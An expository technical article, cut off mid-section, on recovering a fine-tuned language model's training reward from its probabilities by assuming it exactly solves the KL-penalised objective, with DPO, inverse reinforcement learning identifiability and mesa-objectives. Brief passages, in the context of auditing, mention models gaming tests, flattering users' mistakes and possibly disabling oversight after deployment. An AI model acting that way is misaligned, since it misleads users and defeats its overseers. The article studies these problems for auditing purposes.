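# What can be inferred about a trained model's objective by assuming it is optimal

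## The training objective and the model that would solve it exactly

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it follows instructions, solves problems or declines dangerous requests. In much of this fine-tuning, developers choose a reward, which is a score for answers, and the objective is to raise the model's average reward while keeping the model close to the one they started with.

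That problem has an exact solution. We can compute the ideal model's probabilities from the reward, and work backward from those probabilities to compute how much more reward one answer earned than another. So if we assume a real fine-tuned model is the exact solution, its probabilities are evidence about what its training rewarded, even if the developer has published nothing about it. Whether that assumption is justified for real models is a separate question, to be addressed after the mathematics.

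### The methods and their objectives

For a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$. It does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it:

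$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This product is tiny for a long answer, so in practice people use its logarithm, which is a sum over tokens. Below, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, where fine-tuning starts, and $\pi$ is the trained model.

Current recipes usually combine supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning, the three methods listed in *WildTrace* (2026). The open pipeline in *OLMo-Detect* (2026) runs them in that order.

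In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and raise the probability of those answers, maximising $\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, shows that with enough data this amounts to minimising a KL divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

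It is zero when the model $q$ is identical to $p$, the distribution the example answers came from, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. This objective contains no reward, and its ideal solution is a model that answers with the same distribution as whoever wrote the examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples, and training makes the answers that score highly more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train on pairs of answers of which a person preferred one. The usual loss for that network is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the other, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference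 between the two scores. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a variant for tasks with checkable results that replaces the reward model with a program. The program might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or check that a reply obeys a formatting constraint.

In its barest form the objective is the expected reward and nothing else, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) starts from that form for verifiable rewards. It has an awkward solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best possible model under it puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, or spreads it over the winners if several tie. They collect reports of fine-tuned models drifting this way, towards repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarisation,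 dialogue and code generation. A better reward would not help, since the collapse follows even from a perfect one. (They do allow that for a translation or a summary there is a case for wanting only the best output.)

The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

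averaged over the training prompts. The penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much extra reward has to pay for each nat of departure. As Fan notes, the formula is the same for human feedback and for automatic checkers, and only the source of $r$ differs. The penalty is common but optional, though, and everything below depends on it. With $\beta = 0$ the exact solution is the collapsed one, which shows which answer came top and nothing about the ranking beneath it.

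The solution also depends on which model is used as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In multi-stage training, reinforcement learning starts from the previous stage's output, not from the original text predictor. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, instead penalizes divergence from the checkpoint (saved copy) that generated the answers, which in large training systems lags some steps behind the copy that the developers are updating. The formula for the solution has the same form, but it then describes one step of improvement over a recent checkpoint.

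### Deriving the exact solution

Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. The task is to find, among all probability distributions over answers, the one with the highest $J$. Written out as sums, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Take $-\beta$ outside and merge the two sums. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

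$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominator does not add up to one over all answers. Call its total $Z$, and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

Replacing the denominator by $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ and splitting the logarithm gives

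$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best distribution, with a score of $\beta \log Z$. Any other distribution scores lower by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

Zhang traces this result to two earlier reinforcement-learning methods, REPS and MPO, and Fan derives it differently, using a Lagrange multiplier. The result requires a positive $\beta$, a bounded reward, and a reference model that gives some probability to every answer under consideration, because an answer with zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps zero probability under $\pi^*$, however high its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that nobody computes $\pi^*$ for a language model by listing answers. Practical algorithms approach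 it by sampling and may not reach it.

### Running it backwards

Take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \beta \log Z$$

The first term on the right depends only on $\beta$ and the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. The second term is normally unknown, but it is constant for each prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

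In an example with $\beta = 1$, the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Answer | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $r$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r)$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

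The fourth column sums to $Z = 2.793$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the solution. The log-probability ratios in the last column are the rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus $\log Z = 1.03$, so they are spaced exactly 1 apart, as the rewards are.

Answer B became slightly less likely even though its reward was positive, because that reward was below $\beta \log Z$, a kind of average reward over the reference model's answers that gives more weight to high rewards. A negative ratio therefore means that an answer's reward was below this average, which doesn't imply that the reward was low in absolute terms.

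The exact solution scores higher than the obvious alternatives. It has an expected reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32 nats, for a net of 1.03. Leaving the reference model unchanged gives an expected reward of 0.70 with no penalty. Always giving answer C yields a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61 nats, for a net of 0.39. The solution changes with the penalty weight, giving answer C a probability of 0.35 when $\beta = 2$ and 0.80 when $\beta = 0.5$.

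DPO is this inversion put to work as a training method. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the loss for the explicit reward model and replaces each reward in it with $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio plus $\beta \log Z$. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the constants cancel and leave a loss with no separate reward model in it:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\big(\pi(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \log\big(\pi(y_l)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\big]\Big)$$

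Developers can minimise the DPO loss directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is the right way to understand the whole procedure. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the exact solution is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C against A are 0.2 to 0.5, or 0.4. The evidence favours C by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, so the posterior odds are about 3, which is 0.53 against 0.18. Inferring a reward from two models means dividing the posterior by the prior to recover the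 strength of the evidence.

A hard rule can also be written as an evidence factor, such as 0 for any answer containing a curse word and 1 for every other answer. The posterior then gives answers with curse words zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. An automatic checker that awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one works as a softer version of such a rule. Every correct answer gains the same factor, so the exact solution keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers.

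Fan calls $\exp(r/\beta)$ a "pseudo-likelihood", and the "pseudo" is fair because no observation with that probability ever took place. Korbak and colleagues call their own account preliminary. It gives little help in choosing $\beta$, and it does not explain why reward in one well-known set of experiments grew roughly with the square root of the divergence from the reference model. One can also reject the interpretation and keep the same algebra. Someone who wants a system that acts, not one that models text, may hold that it should simply choose the best action, and that the penalty is a practical safeguard against errors in the reward.

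Korbak and colleagues' distinction between two ways of failing does carry over to the present question. Developers can specify the wrong target distribution, or specify the right one and approximate it badly. Anyone who infers a reward from a trained model assumes that the second failure did not happen.

### Three things that "objective" can mean

So far, "objective" has meant what training maximised. People who ask about a model's objective often mean something else, and *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) names the alternatives.

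The *base objective* is the criterion that training used to select the model. For the methods above, it is the reward together with the penalty, as specified in the developer's code.

The *behavioural objective* is what a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, would recover. By that definition every system has one, and even a bottle cap is optimal for the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Assuming that a trained model is optimal can be just as trivial, because any model $\pi$ is the exact solution for the reward $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with $Z = 1$. Tomihari and Sato give a less trivial case, in which the reward is the reference model's own log-probability. The exact solution is then the reference distribution raised to the power $1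 + 1/\beta$ and rescaled, which makes likely answers even likelier. A model that had only become more confident in answers that were already likely would therefore appear to optimise this reward, whether or not it was used in training.

The third meaning is a goal that the model keeps in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues consider a model that internally searches through possible outputs for those that score well by some criterion of its own, which they call the *mesa-objective*. Inputs and outputs alone do not show whether a model does this, because it depends on the model's internal workings. They give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, where the agent goes would depend on which goal it had learned.

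A goal of this third kind need not involve explicit search. The forum post *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that rival predictions about powerful AI systems (that they will seek reward itself, follow a collection of learned habits, or pursue some almost arbitrary long-term aim) are all justified in the same way, because each motivation would produce behaviour that scores well in training. Its sequel, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why it still matters which motivation a system has. A system that games its tests out of a collection of habits tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently, whereas one that games them to gain power later might disable oversight once deployed. The exact solution cannot distinguish these cases, because $J$ averages only over training prompts, and a model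 that maximises it perfectly could still do anything on a prompt that never occurs in training.

### The optimality assumption

The optimality assumption treats the trained model as the exact solution of its stated training objective, so that $\pi = \pi^*$. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption explicitly. It assumes that the model after RLHF equals the model before RLHF multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z$, and it bases its method for recovering $r$ on that equation.

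Their auditor can sample from both models but cannot see the reward or the training logs. Recovering the reward could help such an auditor because fine-tuning can teach a model to exploit flaws in its reward, for instance by padding answers because the reward model favoured long ones, by agreeing with the user's mistakes, or by making software tests pass without doing the task. A list of bad outputs shows what went wrong, whereas a recovered reward might show the common cause and suggest where else to look. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) proposes the same use, treating a fine-tuned model's outputs as expert demonstrations from which the hidden reward can be inferred. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) adds that the preferences that emerge from training are not written down anywhere in the model, so an auditor cannot read them directly, and that many different rewards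 can explain the same behaviour.

If the assumption holds, the auditor recovers the base objective, as far as comparisons between answers to the same prompt can determine it. A developer who already has the reward can use this to check the assumption, but gains little else. Some researchers hope to recover more. Beigi and colleagues write of the objective a model has "actually internalized", which sounds like the third meaning, but an equation about probabilities on sampled prompts cannot establish that by itself. If the assumption is false, the calculation still returns a number for every answer, but the result is a behavioural objective of the bottle-cap sort, and nothing in the calculation distinguishes it from the reward that the developers used.

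## What an exact solution would reveal about the reward

If the trained model is exactly optimal, the inversion formula gives an answer's reward as $\beta$ times its log-probability ratio plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is constant for a given prompt. Anyone who can read both models' probabilities can compute the ratio, but they may not know $\beta$ or the constant, which limits what they can infer about the reward.

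### Comparing answers and comparing prompts

The constant is the net score that the exact solution achieves on the prompt. Computing it requires the rewards themselves, so the ratios alone don't reveal the overall level of reward on a prompt. In the earlier example, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produced ratios of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Rewards of 100, 101 and 102 produce the same ratios, because every answer's weight grows by the same factor and dividing by $Z$ removes it. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that adding any finite amount $C(x)$ to all the rewards on a prompt leaves the exact solution unchanged.

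Suppose an answer to a chemistry question has a ratio of 3 and an answer to a cooking question has a ratio of 1. Training didn't necessarily give the chemistry answer more reward. All answers to the chemistry question may have received low rewards, with this one receiving the highest of them.

The gap between the log ratios of two replies to the same prompt gives the difference in their rewards, in units of $\beta$. If a refusal's log ratio is 4 nats above that of a helpful reply to the chemistry question, the refusal received $4\beta$ more reward. If it is 2 nats below on the cooking question, the refusal received $2\beta$ less. An auditor can also say that the chemistry gap was twice as large, provided that training used the same $\beta$ throughout. To compare the rewards themselves across prompts, the auditor needs to know the reward of at least one reply to each prompt, as when a checker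 is known to give every empty answer zero.

If $\beta$ is unknown, the scale of the reward cannot be determined from the ratios alone, though the order of the answers and the relative sizes of the gaps can. Yamashita and colleagues note that multiplying the reward and the penalty weight by the same positive number leaves the solution unchanged, so large rewards under a heavy penalty can produce the same ratios as small rewards under a light one. For example, a gap of 3 nats corresponds to a reward gap of 3 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.15 if $\beta = 0.05$.

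### Every model is the exact solution for some reward

Any trained model $\pi$ that gives positive probability to the same answers as its reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is optimal for its own implicit reward, because reweighting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives back $\pi$. This reward is made to fit the model.

The argument applies to $\pi$ regardless of how it was produced. A checkpoint from halfway through a training run and the final model are each the exact solution for a different reward. A model that learned only by imitating examples is also the exact solution for some reward, as is a model altered by adding random noise to its parameters. The reference model itself is optimal for any reward that depends only on the prompt. In Yamashita and colleagues' method, the implicit reward changes at every update, and they state that the identity does not mean training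 maximised any fixed reward from the test programs.

Saying that a model is optimal without naming the reward therefore rules out only models whose set of possible answers differs from the reference's. If a prompt has ten possible answers, the trained model supplies nine independent probabilities, since they must sum to one. The reward has ten values, but they can be determined only up to an unknown constant, which leaves nine unknowns. All nine probabilities are needed to determine these, so none is left to check whether the model is optimal.

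If the auditor can restrict the form of the reward, some of the ratios can be used to check the assumptions. Suppose the auditor knows that the reward came from a program that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. Then all correct answers to a prompt must have the same ratio, and all wrong answers must have a ratio that is lower by $1/\beta$. Ratios of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.4 fit this pattern and imply that $\beta$ is about 0.77, but a fourth answer with a ratio of 0.2 would contradict it. Likewise, if the proposed reward depends only on length, two answers of equal length to the same prompt must have equal ratios. A failed check doesn't show whether the restriction or the optimality assumption is wrong. Independent evidence can help to distinguish them, such as the developer's disclosure of the reward or a second model trained on it.

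### Rewards spread over several steps

Many models now act in steps, calling a tool or asking the user a question before choosing what to do next. Even a single answer is a sequence of tokens. The usual description is a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, transition probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a discount $\gamma$, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

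Spreading reward over steps makes the inference more ambiguous. Take an assistant that receives a vague request. It can guess, which ends the task, or it can ask a clarifying question, after which it answers and the task ends. The discount is 0.9. Here are two possible rewards:

| | Guess | Ask | Answer after asking | Value of asking, then answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answering | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
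| Reward for asking | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.8 |

Each course of action has the same value under both rewards, so the two rewards lead to the same behaviour. An assistant that always takes the better option asks every time, and one that picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value asks 79% of the time.

These rewards differ by potential shaping, a transformation that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

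$$r_2(s, a, s') = r_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the example, the potential is 2 in the state just after the question and 0 elsewhere. Over a whole sequence of states, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. For text, with no discounting and zero potential after the last token, this remainder is again the per-prompt constant. Shaping can move reward from one token of an answer to another, so token-level ratios have to be interpreted separately, as advantages.

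Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly which rewards produce the same policy under the three kinds of behaviour that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes. Besides potential shaping, they need one more transformation, which they call $S'$-redistribution. It changes the rewards for particular next states but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. It also allows any change to the reward for a transition that never happens.

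A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\beta)$, where $Q^*$ is the discounted reward from taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness at each step, so it accounts for its own later randomness when valuing an action. Skalse and Abate prove that, for either agent, two rewards lead to the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution.

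The maximum-causal-entropy case covers fine-tuning with a KL penalty. Writing $H$ for entropy, the objective rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}] + \beta H(\pi)$$

so the exact solution is a maximum-entropy policy for the reward $r + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and an auditor who has the reference model can subtract the second term.

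A plain optimal policy, which takes only the best actions, reveals much less about the reward. It shows only which actions are best in each state, so it fits every reward that makes those same actions best. An observer couldn't tell whether the answer after asking earned 2 or 200, because the optimal assistant would always ask in either case.

The ambiguity in the inferred reward is harmless for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies as long as the environment doesn't change. Skalse and Abate show that all the rewards consistent with such a policy rank all policies in the same order, so an auditor can use any of them. But rewards inferred from an ordinary optimal policy are only guaranteed to agree on which policies are best.

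The two rewards can stop agreeing once the environment changes. Suppose the user never replies, so that asking leaves the assistant where it was. Under the reward for answering, asking is now worthless and the assistant should guess. If the reward for asking is given regardless of what follows, asking forever is worth 1.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 18, and the assistant should never stop. The original behaviour contained no unanswered questions, so it can't show how they are rewarded. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the transitions in the new environment differ in even one state, some of the rewards that fitted the old behaviour disagree about the new environment as much as any two rewards can. The same is true if the discount changes, unless actions have no influence on what happens next.

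For an auditor this is an uncomfortable result, since the reason for recovering a reward was to predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

### What happens when the assumed behaviour is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the observer is right about how the agent behaves. Skalse and Abate also determine how wrong IRL's assumptions about behaviour can be while still recovering a usable reward. They use two standards for "usable". The stricter one requires the inferred reward to rank all policies as the true reward does, while the other requires only that both rewards have the same optimal policies.

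By the strict standard, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be wrong only about the temperature $\beta$, and one who assumes maximum causal entropy can be wrong only about the weight on entropy. By the looser standard, the Boltzmann assumption is good enough as long as the agent gives every action some probability and gives the optimal actions the highest probability. The assumption of plain optimality tolerates no error by either standard.

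For a fine-tuned model, a wrong $\beta$ rescales the inferred reward but doesn't change how it ranks outputs. Using the wrong reference model is a more serious error. If the auditor uses $\pi'$ in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the inferred reward contains an extra term, $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi')$, which reflects the difference between the two starting models, not the reward.

Even tiny errors about the discount or the transitions are worse. Suppose the assistant's true discount is 0.89 and it follows the reward for answering, so that asking is worth 0.89 × 2 = 1.78. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.9 can fit its behaviour with a reward of −900.02 for asking and 1,002 for answering, because −900.02 + 0.9 × 1,002 is also 1.78. At the true discount, that reward makes asking worth −8.24 and so ranks guessing above asking, although the assistant mostly asks.

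To measure such errors, Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards that runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, the distance between a reward and its negative. Even an arbitrarily small error in the discount or the transitions can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more, and they describe two rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal. The transitions are known when a model only writes text, since the next state is the old text plus one token, but they are uncertain when the next state includes a web page or a user's reply.

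Skalse and Abate's result on perturbations bears most directly on the optimality assumption. They prove that if the policy differs even slightly from the one the observer assumed, the inferred reward can be nearly the opposite of the true one. This holds however small the difference is, for any behaviour that varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy kinds.

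If a reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and $\beta = 1$, the optimal model gives the first answer a probability of 0.505 when its reward is 0.02 higher than the second's, and 0.495 when it is 0.02 lower. The two rewards rank the answers in opposite orders, but the resulting probabilities differ by only one percentage point.

Skalse and Abate note that their proof needs rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice, and that setting a minimum size for the reward would be a natural way to avoid the problem. This makes the theorem much less of a concern where training changed the model a lot, but it helps less with pairs of answers whose ratios hardly differ. An auditor who reads the probabilities directly has no sampling error, but a small departure from the exact solution can still reverse the apparent preference between two such answers.

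### Can behaviour reveal both the reward and the rationality?

All these results assume a known relation between reward and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were concerned with machines that might infer human values from people's choices, which are systematically biased. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both the reward and the planner.

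An observer cannot infer the reward from the policy alone. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, such as the planner that returns the policy whatever the reward. This holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly, so more observation doesn't help. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either, and in this respect the problem is worse than the usual ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning.

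The natural reply is that some explanations are absurdly contrived and a sensible observer would prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails as well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward together, and they construct three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and returns the observed policy.
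- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the planner greedily takes the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the planner greedily takes the lowest.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the policy, which every explanation must contain in some form. An accurate account of a person must also specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate compared with wine. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the true explanation gives another explanation of about the same length, in which the agent pursues the opposite goals and systematically fails.

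The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The claim that the true account of a person is complex rests on qualitative argument, and the paper labels it a conjecture. Even with these caveats, simplicity fails as a general method. The paper concludes that the observer must add assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot come from observation, and it expresses the hope that fairly minimal ones will be enough.

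People already have much of the missing knowledge about a trained model's planner, because they wrote the program that turned the reward into the model. That program raises the reward, which rules out the explanation with the signs reversed, and its output depends on the reward, which rules out the planner that ignores the reward. A developer can also run the program on rewards they choose and examine the models it produces, whereas nobody can run such experiments on a human's upbringing.

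This reply is good but has limits. Knowing the training procedure doesn't rule out the explanation that the agent is rewarded for doing whatever it does. The implicit reward is one such explanation, and ruling it out also requires knowing something about the reward. Moreover, the planner that the developers wrote is a particular training run, with a finite number of steps and prompts. The optimality assumption replaces it with an idealised planner that always reaches the exact solution.

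The reply also applies only to the base objective, the criterion in the training code. For the goal the model would pursue in new situations, the planner is whatever process inside the model turns goals into outputs. Nobody wrote that process, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies fully to it.

### Narrowing the set with more models or environments

When the relation between reward and behaviour is known, further observations can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, begin with a single maximum-entropy policy. Writing $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the transition probabilities and $\beta$ for the weight on entropy, they show that for every function $v$ of the state there is exactly one reward under which the policy is optimal and $v(s)$ is the value of state $s$:

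$$r(s, a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

The policy carries no information about $v$, which leaves one free number for each state. This makes it hard to separate immediate rewards from future ones. Many IRL methods resolve this by implicitly treating $v$ as constant, which amounts to assuming a short-sighted agent.

Observing the assistant at a second discount would distinguish the two rewards in the example. Under either reward, it would ask 79% of the time at a discount of 0.9. At 0.5, asking and then answering is worth only 1 under the reward for answering, so the assistant would ask 62% of the time. Under the reward for asking, it would still ask 79% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward, under different discounts or different transitions, determine the reward up to a single constant if the two settings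 differ enough, a condition that can be stated exactly in terms of a system of linear equations. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can give the same shaped reward.

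In practice, the two discounts should be far apart. The reward for answering equals the change in the log-odds of asking divided by the change in the discount. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.02 in the log-odds shifts the inferred reward by 0.05. With 0.9 and 0.89, the same error shifts it by 2, which is as large as the reward. Cao and colleagues warn about this sensitivity in general terms because estimates of policies and transitions always contain some error.

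Restricting the form of the reward can make it identifiable without a second environment. If the reward depends only on the state, one policy can be enough to identify it, provided the actions are varied enough and the states are suitably linked. Many policies are not optimal for any reward of this kind, so the restriction also makes the optimality assumption testable. When the task has a fixed end, assuming that the reward stays the same over time can also suffice, because an agent with five steps left faces a different problem from one with two.

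None of this recovers the per-prompt constant. Cao and colleagues observe that if an agent never returns to a state, adding any constant to all the rewards there does not change its behaviour. A prompt is such a state, because the model never returns to it after it starts writing. Studying more models trained on the same prompts therefore does not help determine the constant.

More models do help with $\beta$ and the reference. If developers use the same reward and reference with two penalty weights, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, subtracting the logarithms of the two solutions removes the reference entirely:

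$$\log \pi_1(y \mid x) - \log \pi_2(y \mid x) = r(x, y) \left(\frac{1}{\beta_1} - \frac{1}{\beta_2}\right) + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

In the three-answer example, the log-odds of answer C against answer A are 1.084 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.084 at $\beta = 2$. Dividing the difference of 1 by (1 − 1/2) gives the correct reward gap of 2, without access to the reference model. A third model would provide a test, because for exact solutions the log-odds must lie on a straight line when plotted against $1/\beta$. The line predicts 3.084 at $\beta = 0.5$, and a value far from this would show that at least one of the three models was not the exact solution for the shared reward.

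Suppose two models are trained from different reference models with the same reward and the same $\beta$. If both are optimal, then for any two answers to a prompt, the difference between the answers' log-ratios of trained to reference probability must be the same in both models. Agreement adds no information about the reward, but it supports the optimality assumption with evidence that a single model cannot provide.

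The table shows what an observer can recover, depending on what they already know. Every row except the last assumes the behaviour is exactly optimal in the sense stated.

| Known beforehand | What can then be recovered |
|---|---|
| The trained model alone | Nothing about the reward, since any reward fits with some choice of reference |
| The trained and reference models | The order of answers to the same prompt, and the relative sizes of reward gaps |
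| Both models and $\beta$ | The size of each reward gap between answers to the same prompt |
| Both models, $\beta$, and the reward of one answer per prompt | The reward of every answer, comparable across prompts |
| Two models trained with the same reward and reference at two known values of $\beta$ | Reward gaps within each prompt, without access to the reference |
| One Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy, with its transitions and discount | The ranking of all policies in that environment, with no guarantee for any other |
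| One plain optimal policy, with its transitions and discount | Which policies are optimal in that environment |
| Maximum-entropy policies for one reward in two sufficiently different environments, with the entropy weight | The reward, up to one constant |
| Behaviour alone, with no assumption about how it follows from the reward | Nothing, not even whether the agent seeks or avoids what it brings about |

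## Checking whether the training run led to the assumed solution

Every model is the exact solution for some reward, so comparing two checkpoints can't show whether their log-probability ratios reflect the reward that the developers used. To check that, an auditor needs the training record, which should show the reference model used in the penalty, how the code computed the penalty, the penalty's weight, the number of training steps, and whether other training stages lie between the two checkpoints. Each of these can change the formula that recovers the reward, and for some common ways of training no such formula exists.

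### The reference model

The code may penalise distance from something other than the starting checkpoint, which is the obvious choice of reference. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) studies runs that penalise distance from the base model's distribution raised to a power $\alpha$ and rescaled. The exact solution is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{\alpha} \exp(r/\beta)$. An auditor who takes the plain base model as the reference would infer a reward with an extra term, $\beta(\alpha - 1) \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, two answers with the same reward but base probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 would seem to differ in reward by 1.39.

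The reference model can also change during the run. Zhang's method penalises distance from a recent checkpoint, and some developers periodically replace the reference with the current model. If each round reaches its exact solution, the model after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(k r/\beta)$, where $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of the run. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ therefore produce the same model as one round at $\beta = 0.1$.

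### The form of the penalty

The KL penalty is an average over every possible answer, which is far too many to add up, so the code estimates it from the answers that the model samples. Two estimators are common, K1 and K3. For a single token, with $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, they are

$$\text{K1} = -\log \rho, \qquad \text{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

Both are unbiased, meaning their average over the model's own samples equals the true KL divergence. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and fluctuates less.

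Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, the direction in which a small change to the parameters alters it fastest. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that an unbiased estimate of the penalty can still give a biased gradient. For any estimator $K$, the gradient of its average has two parts:

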